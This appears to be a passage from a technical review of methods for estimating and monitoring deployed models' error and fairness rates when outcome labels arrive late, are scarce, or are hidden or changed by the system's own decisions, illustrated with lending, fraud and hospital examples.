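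An estimate can be biased when labels for one class take longer to arrive than labels for another, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a fraud detector flags ten payments a day, of which four are fraudulent and six honest, so its precision is 40%. The bank clears honest payments after 5 days but takes 60 days to confirm a fraud. Of the payments flagged in the last 100 days, it has labels for 570 honest ones and 160 fraudulent ones, so precision appears to be 22%.

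This problem does not affect recall, because recall is calculated only from the frauds, whose labels all arrive equally late. Prati and de Faria report a simulation with delays of 60 steps for positive cases and 5 for negative ones, in which recall was 85.9% among labelled cases but 71.1% with every label available. Chance is a better explanation for the difference than the unequal delay to which they attribute it, because the figures come from a single run and rest on the equivalent of about 20 positive cases. The simulated scores imply a true recall of 81%, between the two figures. In 200 runs of another simulation with similar delays, the average difference was 0.3 points.

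Estimates of recall become biased when the label delay depends on the detector's decision. A detector might flag 70 of 100 frauds. If investigators confirm those 70 within days, but the 30 missed frauds come to light only when customers complain two months later, recent recall appears to be 100% when it is actually 70%.

Unequal delays can also create a false gap between groups. Suppose 8% of borrowers in each of groups A and B eventually default, but three quarters of the defaults in A are recorded by month six and only half of those in B. At month six, the default rates appear to be 6% and 4%. Unequal delays can also hide a real gap until the slower group's labels arrive. Records of group membership may arrive late too, which adds another source of error.

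### Counting pending cases by their probability

Prati and de Faria describe the available labels with an observation mask. For case k at time t,

O_k(t) = 1 if k + Δ_k ≤ t and A_k = 1, and 0 otherwise.

Δ_k is the label delay, and A_k is 1 if the label will ever arrive and 0 otherwise. A loan made in month 3 with a delay of 12 months has a mask of 0 until month 15 and 1 from then on. For a rejected applicant, A_k is 0, so the mask stays at 0. Writing the two conditions separately distinguishes a late label from one that will never arrive because of the system's own decision.

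Until a case's label arrives, the method counts the case by its estimated probability, so a loan with a 5% chance of default counts as 0.05 of a default and 0.95 of a repayment. When the label arrives, the monitor replaces these amounts with the true outcome. The result is unbiased if the probabilities are calibrated and if, among cases with the same score and decision, the arrival of a label does not depend on the outcome.

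The lender's loans don't meet the second condition, because the labels for defaults arrive first. Suppose the default risk is still 8%, the predictions are perfectly calibrated, and 40 of the eventual 80 defaults are known by month six. The method counts those 40 in full and adds the probabilities that the 960 pending loans had on the day of approval, which sum to about 76 defaults. The total is 116, or 11.6%, so the lender appears to violate the limit even though it meets it.

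The lender could correct this by lowering the probability for each loan that has gone six months without a default. The probability falls from 5% to 2.6% for borrowers with long credit histories and from 15% to 8.1% for those with short histories, which brings the expected total back to 80. But this correction requires knowing the share of defaults that show by month six, which the lender didn't know in the earlier example.

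In the experiments, when labels took 25 steps on average and all eventually arrived, the interim estimate of recall was no less biased than the simple one, but it varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points instead of 5.2. But when positive labels took about 60 steps and negative ones about 5, the interim estimate was 5.5 points too high on average, while the simple estimate was almost unbiased.

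The method was more useful when labels were also missing. In a simulation with the same unequal delays, where the system obtained labels for only a tenth of the cases it flagged, the simple estimate of recall was 44 points too low and the interim estimate was 9 points too high. On real card payments with simulated delays and missing labels, the interim estimate of recall was 1 point too low without a delay and 14 points too low with an average delay of 300 payments. On network attack records, it was 0.4 points too low with or without the delay. Prati and de Faria did not establish why delay affected the two datasets so differently.

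The difference between the simple and interim estimates of accuracy also depends on the model's calibration. In a test on US flights, where the outcome is known only after landing, the model's average confidence was 73% but its accuracy was 64%. The two estimates differed by 9 points, about the same as the difference between confidence and accuracy. After recalibration on the labels that had arrived, the estimates differed by less than 2 points.

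If the delay is longer than the monitoring window, every case in the window is still pending, and the estimate consists entirely of the model's own predictions. Prati and de Faria also simulated this case, and their recall estimates were off by less than 1 point on average. But they designed the simulated probabilities to be close to the truth and kept the relation between inputs and outcomes fixed. If a downturn raised default risk among the lender's borrowers from 8% to 12% and the model still predicted 8% on average, the interim estimate for last month's loans would be about 8%.

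### From old labels to present risk

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that even a complete and unbiased set of old labels cannot establish the current risk without an assumption about how fast the risk can change. The proof shows that everything observed so far is equally consistent with all of today's automated decisions turning out to be right and with all of them turning out to be wrong. No calculation based on those observations can therefore rule out either outcome.

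Deng therefore adds an allowance for change. If the risk can rise by at most L per month, then

upper bound on current risk = upper bound on past risk + L × average age of the labelled cases.

With a delay of d months and a window of W months, the average age of the loans in the window is d + (W − 1)/2 months. A longer window contains more loans but also older ones. The table applies this to the lender, assuming an 8% default rate in every past month and using the upper end of a 95% interval.

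| Window | Upper bound on past risk | Average age | Bound now, risk rises at most 0.05 points a month | Bound now, risk rises at most 0.1 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.7% | 12 months | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| 6 months | 8.7% | 14.5 months | 9.4% | 10.1% |
| 12 months | 8.5% | 17.5 months | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| 24 months | 8.3% | 23.5 months | 9.5% | 10.7% |

With the smaller allowance, the lender can show that it meets the 10% limit using six or more months of loans, but with the larger one, none of the windows is enough, even though every past month was well within the limit.

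Deng tested the approach on fraud data, where a system could approve payments automatically only if random checks showed that the error rate was low enough. On two days of European card payments, with 10% checked, the evidence was sufficient for automatic approval 25% of the time with instant labels but only 3% of the time with a simulated seven-hour delay.

The allowance for daily change in risk mattered even more. On a set of online payments with a three-day delay, the system could handle 84% of cases automatically if Deng assumed no change in risk, but only 5% if the risk could rise each day by a fortieth of the permitted error rate. Past labels did not help in choosing between these assumptions. When Deng tried to derive a safe allowance from them, the typical result was 8 to 16 times the permitted error rate, because there were too few checks to rule out large changes.

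Allowing for too little change can lead to approving a system whose risk exceeds its limit. In a simulation where the current risk was 5% above the limit, this happened in up to 99.96% of runs when no change was assumed and up to 61% when half the true change was assumed, compared with 4% when the allowance was correct.

### Scoring the quality of the evidence

Solozobov doesn't estimate the risk itself but scores how far the available evidence can support a decision. The score combines four dimensions, each between 0 and 1:

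- Completeness is the share of recent decisions that have labels.
- Freshness falls exponentially with the age of the latest labels.
- Reliability is how well the model performs, measured here by its F1 score.
- Representativeness is how closely current inputs resemble those in the reference data.

The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 in that order. A further factor reduces the whole score if completeness falls below 0.6 or reliability falls below its own threshold. Solozobov treats a score of at least 0.8 as sufficient evidence and a score below 0.5 as insufficient.

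The evaluation used 590,540 online payments from the public IEEE-CIS dataset, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. A simple model trained on the first 30 days had an F1 score of 0.133. Starting from that value, Solozobov simulated blind periods of up to 180 days:

| Simulated change | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.510 | 0.418 | 0.325 | 0.040 |
| Covariate shift | 0.484 | 0.346 | 0.224 | 0.020 |
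| Concept shift | 0.424 | 0.242 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

The "concept shift" also makes fraud rarer, so it includes a prior shift. More importantly, the scores come from formulas that Solozobov chose for how fast each dimension declines, and only the starting values come from the payments. The lower score under concept shift therefore follows from the assumption that concept shift damages reliability most, and isn't independent evidence for that assumption.

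The score depends heavily on the chosen parameters. Solozobov's usual reliability threshold for fraud is 0.7, but the evaluation used 0.15 to suit the weak model. With the usual threshold, the score would have been about 0.14 on day zero, when every label was present and fresh. Even with the lower threshold, it starts at about 0.66, so this model could never have reached the 0.8 that counts as sufficient. The score also depends on how fast freshness declines. If it declined half as fast, the day-60 score without shift would be about 0.48 instead of 0.418.

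Solozobov says that each organisation must set its own weights and thresholds and that the study does not validate any particular response to a score. Completeness and the age of the labels are still worth reporting because an operator can read both directly from its records. But the lender can't tell from a combined score of 0.418 whether its default rate could be above 10%. Deng's allowance is also an assumption, but the lender can state it in percentage points of default risk and debate whether it is plausible.

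In a separate test, Solozobov changed the fraud labels but not the inputs, and monitors that used no labels missed the change in all five periods. In the last period, the score based on those monitors was 0.294, the same as without the change, while the score based on true labels was 0.008.

### Predicting errors before the labels arrive

Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard instead train a second model to predict the fraud model's mistakes. They divide past payments into three successive periods. They train the fraud model on the first and run it on the second, where the labels show which payments it got wrong. They then train the second model to recognise such payments from the same inputs, and test it on the third period. The second model can be larger and slower than the fraud model because it doesn't have to decide on payments in real time.

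During the blind period, the second model estimates the probability that the fraud model is wrong about each new payment. If that probability is above a threshold, the payment counts as an estimated false positive if the fraud model flagged it, and as an estimated missed fraud if the fraud model let it through. The system raises an alert if estimated false positives, or their ratio to true positives, rise more than 25% above a baseline. It also raises an alert if the estimated share of fraud losses caught falls below 75% of its baseline.

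Sethi and colleagues tested the method on two private datasets from a payment network. One covered nine months of card payments from a large bank, with more than 3 million a month. They report that the method detected degradation before the true labels were available, and significantly better than statistical tests and recent drift detectors.

The published formula for the share of fraud losses caught can't be used as printed during a blind period, because it divides by the total value of true frauds, which nobody knows until the labels arrive. An operator would have to estimate that total too, for instance by adding the estimated values of missed and caught frauds.

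The second model is also trained on late labels. The published design requires only that the three periods follow one another. In live use, an operator with a six-month delay would have to train the second model on payments at least six months old. That model could then detect that the fraud model was making a familiar kind of mistake more often, such as false alarms on holiday purchases. It would have much more trouble detecting the fraud model's failures on a fraud technique that appeared last month, because its training examples would include none of those failures.

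## Estimating violations when labels are scarce or absent

A lender whose labels arrive late eventually finds out whether it broke its limit. Other operators never find out, or can pay experts to judge only a few cases. Several methods estimate an error rate without labels from deployment, but each works only if some part of the data has stayed the same, and usually only labels can confirm that it has.

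### Why every label-free estimate needs an assumption

A label-free monitor has labelled records from before release, but from deployment it has only the inputs and the model's outputs. The model computes its outputs from the inputs, so they add no information about the outcomes. If concept shift changes the outcomes without changing the inputs, the monitor's data stay the same, and so does any estimate it calculates from them.

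The lender's model gives each of the 700 borrowers with long credit histories a 5% chance of default, which was correct at release. Then their true default rate rises to 10%, while their applications look the same as before. The 300 borrowers with short histories still default at 15%, so the overall rate is now 11.5%, which violates the 10% limit. A label-free estimate that was right at release still gives 8%.

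A more sophisticated calculation wouldn't help, because any estimate for the long-history borrowers would be off by at least 2.5 points for at least one of the two possible true rates, 5% and 10%. Likewise, a monitor with a 5% chance of raising an alarm when the rate is 5% has the same chance of raising one when the rate is 10%.

Collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this for monitors that set a separate threshold for each class. More inputs make it possible to describe the inputs more precisely, but they don't reduce identification uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of the possible relations between inputs and labels holds.

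Despite this argument, label-free monitors may sometimes work, because real concept shifts often leave traces in the inputs. For example, higher rents might show up as higher reported housing costs. But the monitor can use a trace only if someone already knows what it implies for defaults.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be estimated if and only if just one relation between inputs and outcomes is consistent with the old labelled data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift. Therefore, no single method works for every kind of shift.

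In the lender's downturn, the estimated default rate depends heavily on which kind of shift the lender assumes. The share of borrowers with short histories rises from 30% to about 31%. If the lender assumes covariate shift, it applies the old default rates to the new mix and estimates that 8.1% of borrowers will default, which is within the limit. If it assumes prior shift, it estimates 12%, because 56% of defaulters but only 28% of repayers have short histories. Both calculations are correct given their assumptions. In practice the lender would also need many more than 1,000 loans, because chance alone typically moves the monthly share by about 1.5 points.

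Sometimes the inputs can rule out an assumption. After the student campaign, 60% of borrowers have short histories. No mixture of the old defaulters and repayers could have more than 56% with short histories, so prior shift alone can't explain the change.

Unlabelled data can also be enough under weaker assumptions. *Is Unsupervised Performance Estimation Impossible When Both Covariates and Labels shift?* introduces "sparse joint shift", in which the labels and a few of the inputs change together, and gives mathematical conditions under which the change can be identified from unlabelled data. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, concludes that unlabelled data can reveal covariate shift but that identifying concept shift inherently requires labels.

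### Estimating errors from calibrated confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) assumes that the model's probabilities are still calibrated on the current data. It resembles Prati and de Faria's way of counting pending cases, except that every case is pending. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate any measure that depends on the numbers of true and false positives and negatives.

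If the model flags a case and gives it probability s of being positive, the method counts s of a true positive and 1 − s of a false positive. If the model doesn't flag the case, the method counts s of a missed positive and 1 − s of a true negative. With a short credit history as the warning flag, the lender's 1,000 loans give these totals:

| Borrowers | Predicted default rate | Expected defaults | Expected repayments |
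|---|---|---|---|
| 300 flagged | 15% | 45 | 255 |
| 700 not flagged | 5% | 35 | 665 |

The estimated precision is 45/300, or 15%, and the estimated recall is 45/80, or 56%. The estimated default rate is 8%.

The method also gives a probability distribution for each measure. It treats each loan as a coin toss weighted by the predicted probability and calculates how much the totals could vary. For these loans, the 95% interval is about 6.3% to 9.7% for the default rate and 46% to 67% for recall. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the estimated shares of right and wrong predictions are correct on average and approach the true shares as cases accumulate.

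The interval accounts for random variation in which borrowers default, but not for errors in the model's predicted probabilities. If the long-history borrowers' default rate rises to 10% and the model still predicts 5%, the interval remains 6.3% to 9.7% even though the true rate is 11.5%. A lender that relied on the interval would be confident of meeting the limit.

Calibration can also fail under covariate shift, even though each kind of borrower is as risky as before. Suppose the model predicts a 10% default risk for two equally common kinds of borrower, salaried people who default at 6% and self-employed people who default at 14%. The prediction is right on average. If the self-employed become three quarters of these borrowers, the true rate rises to 12%, but the prediction remains 10%. In *Confidence-based monitoring*, Kivimäki (2025) identifies this loss of calibration as a weakness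 of earlier confidence-based methods.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) corrects for it with a method called PAPE (probabilistic adaptive performance estimation). Like WATCH, PAPE reweights the old cases to match the new inputs. It then recalibrates the predictions on the weighted cases and applies CBPE. In the example, each self-employed borrower gets a weight of 1.5 and each salaried borrower 0.5, which raises the prediction from 10% to the correct 12%.

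For measures that are averages over cases, such as accuracy, Białek and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by no more than the average calibration error on the new data. If the recalibrated probabilities are off by 2 points on average, the estimated accuracy is off by at most 2 points. But nobody can measure that calibration error without new labels, so PAPE instead assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. It also needs old cases that resemble the new ones, since it has nothing to reweight for a kind of borrower the lender has never had.

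The team tested PAPE on US census data, using five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states and five types of model. After they excluded small datasets and models that did worse than guessing, 959 combinations of task, state and model remained. They trained the models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on 2016, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. They report that PAPE estimated accuracy, AUC and F1 more closely than all the other methods, including CBPE. But consecutive years of one survey in one state probably differ only mildly, so this is limited evidence about severe shifts.

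Other tests have found larger errors. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests an estimator labelled AC, which usually stands for average confidence. CBPE estimates accuracy the same way. The AC estimator's error generally grew as the mix of predicted classes moved away from where it started. An alternative that used the class mix in the training data as its reference showed no such trend, and most of its errors were below 10 percentage points. A lender whose default rate is only 2 points from its limit would need a much more precise estimate.

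*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) reports that CBPE was less accurate under concept drift in preliminary experiments on other real data. According to the paper, the method may then understate changes in performance because it captures only the part due to a changed population.

Faulty data can mislead these methods too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from. The paper studies population changes and data faults that occur together. Suppose a broken link to the credit bureau makes 100 of the lender's 700 long-history borrowers look like short-history borrowers. The recorded share of short histories rises from 30% to 40%, and a method that assumes covariate shift estimates a default rate of 9%. The true rate is still 8%, because the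 same people are borrowing.

### Tracking cases where the model probably errs

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's supervised test to unlabelled data. Like the Mastercard team, they train a second model to predict the first model's errors. Because they expect these predictions to be inaccurate, they use them only to separate cases with large errors from cases with small ones, not to estimate the average error directly.

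Their method first uses labelled data to choose two thresholds, one that defines a large true error and another for the predicted error. The monitor flags every case whose predicted error is above the second threshold. The method picks the pair of thresholds that catches the largest share of large errors while keeping the share of flags that are false at or below a set limit, such as 20%. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases it flags.

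Suppose 20% of cases have large errors at release and the monitor flags 15% of all cases, of which 12 points are correct flags and 3 points are false ones. Later it flags 30% of cases. If false flags still make up at most 3 points, at least 27% of cases now have large errors, so the share has risen from 20%. In general,

share with large errors ≥ share flagged now − share falsely flagged at release.

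The monitor replaces the share currently flagged with a lower confidence sequence and adds margins for the limited data from release. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the original share plus a tolerance.

The calculation assumes that, averaged over the deployment so far, false flags make up no larger a share of cases than they did at release. If 18 of the 30 percentage points were false flags, only 12% of cases would be correctly flagged, the same as before, and the alarm could be false. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations of it in their experiments.

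The assumption protects against false alarms, but even when it holds perfectly, the monitor can miss a violation. When long-history borrowers start to default at 10% with the same inputs as before, the second model's predictions don't change, so the monitor flags the same share of cases and misses the violation.

Because the first test misses many changes, the researchers propose a more sensitive one. It compares the new lower bound with the 12% of cases that were correctly flagged at release, rather than with the full 20% that had large errors. If the monitor flags 18% of cases, the lower bound is 15%, which triggers the second test but not the first. However, the second test can also raise an alarm when large errors have only become easier to recognise. If large errors still make up 20% of cases but the monitor now catches 15 of those 20 percentage points, the bound rises although the model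 is no worse.

The experiments mostly used the more sensitive test. In one set, the researchers removed part of the training data, such as most homes above the median value of some feature, then gradually brought such cases back in deployment. They generated more than 7,000 shifts from four datasets, including one on home-equity credit. The error predictions were poor, explaining about 10% to 26% of the variation in true errors. Even so, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Estimating the average error directly from the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false. These shifts suited the method because the returning cases came from the same datasets and their relation to the outcomes had not changed.

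In a second, harder experiment, the researchers trained an income model for each US state on 2014 census data and tested it on other states and years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, but 1.9% of its alarms were false. The average alarm came about 430 cases after the shift. Tracking the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts. An alarm from this method is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model still works.

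### Disagreement among plausible models

Many models can fit the same labelled data about equally well. The choice between them matters little if they also agree on the new cases, but if they disagree, some must be wrong, and the deployed model may be one of them. In the lender's old data, for example, a high income and a long credit history may usually go together, so a model based on either works well, but the two models disagree about well-paid recent graduates, who have short credit histories.

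D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring), from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turns this idea into a test with three steps:

1. Developers train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The average over this range determines the deployed model's prediction.
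2. They draw many batches of old cases. For each batch, they sample several alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model.
3. In deployment, the monitor does the same with a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above, say, the 90th percentile of the rates from old batches.

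If a batch has 50 cases and three alternative sets differ from the deployed model on 4, 6 and 9 of them, the highest disagreement rate is 9 of 50, or 18%. If 90% of old batches had a rate of 14% or less, the monitor raises an alarm because 18% exceeds that limit. The monitor needs no training data after release, which is useful when privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

With the alarm threshold at the 90th percentile, about 10% of batches raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. This rate is per batch, so a lender that tested one independent batch a month would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

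Nguyen and colleagues also prove guarantees for an idealised version that searches every model with a low enough error on the old data. Given enough cases, it keeps false alarms near the chosen rate when disagreement hasn't increased and reliably detects a large enough increase. The practical version only samples from plausible predictions, so it may miss the model that disagrees most or include one that fits the old data badly.

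Disagreement between models can be linked to actual errors only if the true relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If it does, and the true relation is among the candidate models, then a rise in the deployed model's errors means at least one good candidate disagrees with it more than before. But more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more errors, because the deployed model may be right where the alternatives are wrong.

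The paper's condition for disagreement to prove deterioration can't be met once the inputs have shifted. Disagreement between two models would have to rise by more than 2κ, where κ is an upper limit on how much the share of any set of cases can change. The cases on which the two models disagree are one such set, so their share can rise by at most κ.

The experiments tested how often D3M detected shifts known to harm a model. The table compares D3M with Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring. Both methods used a 10% significance level.

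| Data | Cases per batch | Detected by D3M | Detected by Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, new hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% |
| | 20 | 25% | 57% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% |
| Photographs, newly collected set | 10 | 40% | 37% |
| | 20 | 45% | 54% |
| | 50 | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% |
| | 20 | 93% | 100% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% |

D3M was usually somewhat less sensitive. Its results were erratic on the heart data, where its detection rate with 50 cases per batch had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and say the method needs careful tuning.

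They also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell clearly, and both D3M and the other methods detected the change. The lender could use such a test to notice unfamiliar applicants, but it couldn't learn from an alarm whether the default rate was 9% or 12%.

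### Correcting cheap labels with a few true ones

A monitor with even a few true labels from the current data no longer has to assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes is stable. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of true labels with a large set of easily obtained proxy labels, such as another model's predictions. The monitor uses the true labels to estimate the proxy's error and correct for it.

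Suppose an operator wants to know a system's error rate. Proxy labels for 10,000 cases give 6%. Experts then check another 200 cases chosen at random. On those 200, the proxy labels give an error rate of 6.5% (13 errors), but the experts find 9% (18 errors). The proxy understates the rate by 2.5 points, so the corrected estimate is

6% + (9% − 6.5%) = 8.5%.

The operator could also ignore the proxy and use the experts' 9%. Both estimates are right on average, so the corrected one is preferable only if it is more precise, which depends on whether the proxy finds the same errors as the experts. In the table below, the totals stay at 13 and 18 errors while the overlap varies.

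| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 expert labels alone | 9% | 5.0% to 13.0% |
| Corrected, 12 errors in common | 8.5% | 5.9% to 11.1% |
| Corrected, 5 errors in common | 8.5% | 4.0% to 13.0% |

With 12 errors in common, the 200 expert labels give an estimate about as precise as 460 would without a proxy. With only 5 in common, the proxy adds more noise than it removes. None of the intervals is narrow enough to show whether the system meets a 10% limit. If the estimate stayed at 8.5%, the operator would need about 650 expert labels with the good proxy to bring the top of the interval below 10%, and about 1,330 without a proxy.

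Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turn this correction into a sequential monitor. At each step t, it computes

R̂ = η × (proxy risk on unlabelled cases) + (true risk on labelled cases) − η × (proxy risk on labelled cases).

The factor η sets how much the estimate relies on the proxy. Setting η = 1 gives the correction above, and at η = 0 the monitor ignores the proxy. The best value depends on how strongly the proxy and true losses correlate. In the example, it is about 0.9 when the two have 12 errors in common and about 0.3 when they have 5.

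The estimate is unbiased for any η that the monitor fixes before it receives the data for that step, so the monitor sets η from recent steps. If it set η using the current labels, it could select values that happened to produce an alarm.

The rule for raising an alarm is the same as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. The limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift and any quality of proxy. A bad proxy only makes detection slower. But the labelled cases must be a random sample of the current ones. If experts checked only cases that customers complained about, the correction would measure the proxy's mistakes on complaints and apply them to all cases.

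Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction-powered monitor on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model from 2024, which answered questions on subjects including medicine and common sense. Each step supplied one question with a true label and 15 with proxy labels from a second language model. They introduced harder questions after step 200, and the running risk crossed its limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 on average, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. Model judges also make errors, which matter more when the requirement concerns safety.

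The proxy shortened the delay from about 250 steps to 220 (12%) and required 15 proxy labels per step. Better proxies led to earlier alarms. With η adjusted automatically, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Compared with fixing η at 1, adjusting it made the alarm about 19 steps earlier with the weakest model and 11 steps earlier with the strongest.

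The default setting in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A lender that tolerated only 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm. Detection was also slow because the monitor tracked the running risk, so bad steps first had to offset 200 good ones.

In another test, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs. The risk crossed its limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with the proxy and 800 without it. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the test.

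*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the idea to true-positive rates, false-positive rates and AUC, which could help with requirements such as equal opportunity. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combines bets on labelled and unlabelled cases. In simulated concept shifts, adding the bets on unlabelled cases made detection considerably more likely. This is consistent with the impossibility argument because the test also uses true labels.

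### Spending a labelling budget

An operator that can pay for some labels has to decide which cases to label and when. One option is to check most heavily at the start. Suppose a health service lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

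Approval in advance provides labels and also lets the physician stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. Later reviews can only limit the harm. Approving cases in advance therefore makes sense while the error rate is least certain.

However, the early stages give only moderate evidence about rare errors. If the physician found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3/n rule. After 500 cases without an error, the upper bound would be about 0.6%. A system with a 1% error rate would have a 37% chance of making no errors in the first 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance of making none in all 500.

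Those 500 reviews can't detect a change that comes later, such as a software update or a new type of patient. Only the weekly sample can do that, so its size determines how long a violation lasts. Suppose the limit on errors is 1% and the monitor uses the betting test with δ = 5%, the best stake and a fresh start after the 500th case:

| True error rate | Reviews needed | Time at 20 reviews a week | Time at 100 reviews a week |
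|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73 | 4 weeks | 5 days |
| 2% | 765 | 38 weeks | 8 weeks |

If the service issued 1,000 prescriptions a week, an error rate of 2% would produce about 760 wrong prescriptions in the 38 weeks before the alarm. A sensible plan would therefore base the weekly sample size on the smallest violation that must be caught quickly, and return to full review after a major update.

The physician's judgement can show that a prescription was inappropriate, but not whether the patient's skin improved. A reviewer who sees the AI's choice first may also be inclined to agree with it. Having some reviewers choose a treatment before they see the AI's answer would help measure that tendency.

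Random samples are the simplest to interpret, but they use most of the reviews on easy cases. Suppose 10% of cases are difficult and have a 30% error rate, while the other 90% have a 1% error rate, making the overall rate 3.9%. With 100 randomly chosen reviews, the standard error is about 1.9 points. If the operator instead reviews 34 difficult cases and 66 easy ones, the standard error falls to about 1.35 points. Random sampling would need about twice as many reviews to achieve this.

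The operator must then weight the results by how common each type of case is. The 100 reviews would contain about 11 errors, but the correct estimate of the error rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%. The operator must also keep reviewing some cases that look easy, because concept shift can cause errors in them without any visible change in the inputs. An alarm from a label-free method such as D3M is a good reason to buy extra labels, but for the same reason, the operator shouldn't wait for one before buying any.

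The lender's most important label is whether a borrower repays, and spending more on review can't reveal it early. A reviewer can check 200 random loans for false income statements or missing documents, but can't know whether a borrower will still be paying in month eleven. A loan officer's prediction would be another proxy, and the lender could correct it only with data from completed loans. The repaid loans among these would be at least a year old.

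## Outcomes hidden or changed by the system's own decisions

A lender can never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, however much it spends on reviews. This is called the selective labels problem, because labels exist only for cases that the system decided in one way. In other cases, the outcome is visible but the system has changed it. If a hospital's model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and staff treat the patient in time, the patient stays well and the prediction looks wrong. This effect of a system's predictions or decisions on the outcomes it predicts is called performativity.

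### Outcomes nobody sees

The missing labels matter for equal opportunity, but not for the lender's default limit, which covers only approved loans, or for its approval gap. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets demographic parity aside because that measure doesn't depend on the missing labels.

In the earlier example, 500 of the 540 approved applicants from group A repaid, as did 420 of the 460 from group B. If no rejected applicant from A would have repaid but every one from B would have, the true-positive rates are 100% for A and 44% for B. In the opposite case, they are 52% for A and 100% for B. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 56 points in favour of A to 48 points in favour of B. Approving more loans under the same rule would not narrow that range.

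Lenders often rely on reject inference, which uses the records of approved applicants to estimate how rejected ones would have repaid. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this method in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states that the data determine how rejected applicants would have repaid if approval depends only on recorded facts and every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. A loan officer who considers information that isn't on the form violates the first condition, and a fixed cut-off violates the second.

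Testing a credit model only on approved applicants also misstates its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole, according to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Retraining on approved applicants can reinforce the error. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a system accepts only one kind of case, and all of those cases turn out well. Each retraining then favours the largest weight the model allows for that kind, and the system learns nothing about the other kinds.

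### Outcomes the system changes

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100, which prevents 20 of the 40 cases, so the hospital records only the other 20. Measured precision falls from 40% to 20%, although the model ranks patients as well as before. If 45 of the 900 unflagged patients deteriorate, measured recall also falls, from 40/85 (47%) to 20/65 (31%).

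The count alone doesn't distinguish this success from a failure. If staff ignored the flags and the model had become half as precise, 20 of the 100 flagged patients would also deteriorate.

Retraining on these records could undo the benefit. The new model would learn that such patients have a 20% risk. If staff treated only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they would leave this group untreated, and 40 would deteriorate again. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same danger for QRISK3, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A high score can lead a doctor to prescribe statins, so a version retrained on the outcomes would underestimate the risk for similar patients.

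### Which quantity to limit

The hospital could set a limit on the risk patients would face without intervention, which is 40% among flagged patients, or on the harm they experience with the system in use, which is 20%. The risk without intervention shows whether the model still identifies the right people, but the hospital has to estimate it for the patients it treated. The hospital can count the harm with the system in use directly. The lender's default limit also applies to outcomes with the system in use.

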